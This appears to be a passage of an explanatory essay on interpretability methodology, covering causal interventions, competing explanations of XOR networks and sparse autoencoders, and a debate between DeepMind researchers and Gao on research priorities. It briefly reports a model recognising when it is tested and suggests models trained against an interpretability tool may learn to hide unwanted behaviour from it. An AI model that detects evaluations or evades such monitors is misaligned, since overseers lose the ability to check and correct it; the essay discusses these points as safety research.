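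Intervening on several parts at once can reveal how they are organised. In mice, neurons in both halves of the brain maintain a pattern of activity while the animal prepares to move. When scientists briefly silenced one side, its pattern quickly returned, but when they silenced both, it did not return before the movement was due. Each side can therefore preserve the pattern and restore it in the other. The same approach would reveal how heads A and B are related, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. A network with 100 candidate components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

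How much of this evidence researchers need depends on what they claim. To make Sonnet 4.5 less aware of tests, Anthropic needed a direction with the right causal effect, but did not need to know how the model recognised a test. Showing that a model has no other way of recognising tests would require much more evidence.

### When do two explanations compete?

Two explanations of a model can both be true if they describe it at different levels. For example, "the model identifies the state and then its capital" is compatible with a list of the neurons that carry out each step. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing whether an explanation still holds in another model or training run. Sometimes the components change but the algorithm stays much the same, so the algorithm is the better level for a general explanation in those cases.

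Explanations are rivals when they predict different results for the same quantity or the same intervention. For example, two of the explanations for how Méloux and colleagues' networks compute XOR disagree about the intermediate steps. When A and B are both true, the steps "A or B" and "A and B" in one algorithm are both true, while the steps "A without B" and "B without A" in the other are both false.

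Both interpretations could still be right if the network contains two separate mechanisms. Researchers could disable the neurons assigned to one algorithm and check whether the other still works. If both algorithms are assigned to the same neurons, researchers can't run this test, and the choice between the interpretations may depend on which one predicts more about the rest of the network.

The same standard applies to SAEs. Two different dictionaries conflict only if each is supposed to list the units that the model itself uses. Hu and colleagues offer principles but no new experiments, and they don't say how many alternatives researchers must rule out before accepting an explanation. Still, stating what an explanation excludes would make many disagreements easier to test.

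### Facts and priorities

Whether large networks have explanations of manageable length is a factual question, and so is whether findings from small or sparse models apply to other models. Researchers also disagree about how long simpler methods will keep working. In the comments on Gao's essay, one supporter of ambitious research argues that if developers use an interpretability tool to correct a model during training, the model may learn to produce the unwanted behaviour in ways the tool doesn't detect. The supporter thinks deeper understanding might be harder to evade. Experiments can test this by training models against different tools and measuring how quickly each tool stops detecting the behaviour.

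Other differences are about priorities. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they give extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years because they think their work would matter most in that case. Someone with the same forecast could still prefer a small chance of much deeper understanding. The team also accepts that its emphasis on safety applications is less relevant to people whose main goal is scientific knowledge.

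The DeepMind team thinks that even ambitious work should be judged by its results on tasks, while Gao would reward explanations for being more rigorous, even before they have any use. Choosing between these tests depends partly on whether more faithful explanations later turn out to be more useful, which is a factual question, and partly on a judgment about how long to wait for the answer.

The two sides disagree less than their essays' titles suggest. Nanda and colleagues argue that an additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on practical problems, but they don't want ambitious research to stop. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying.
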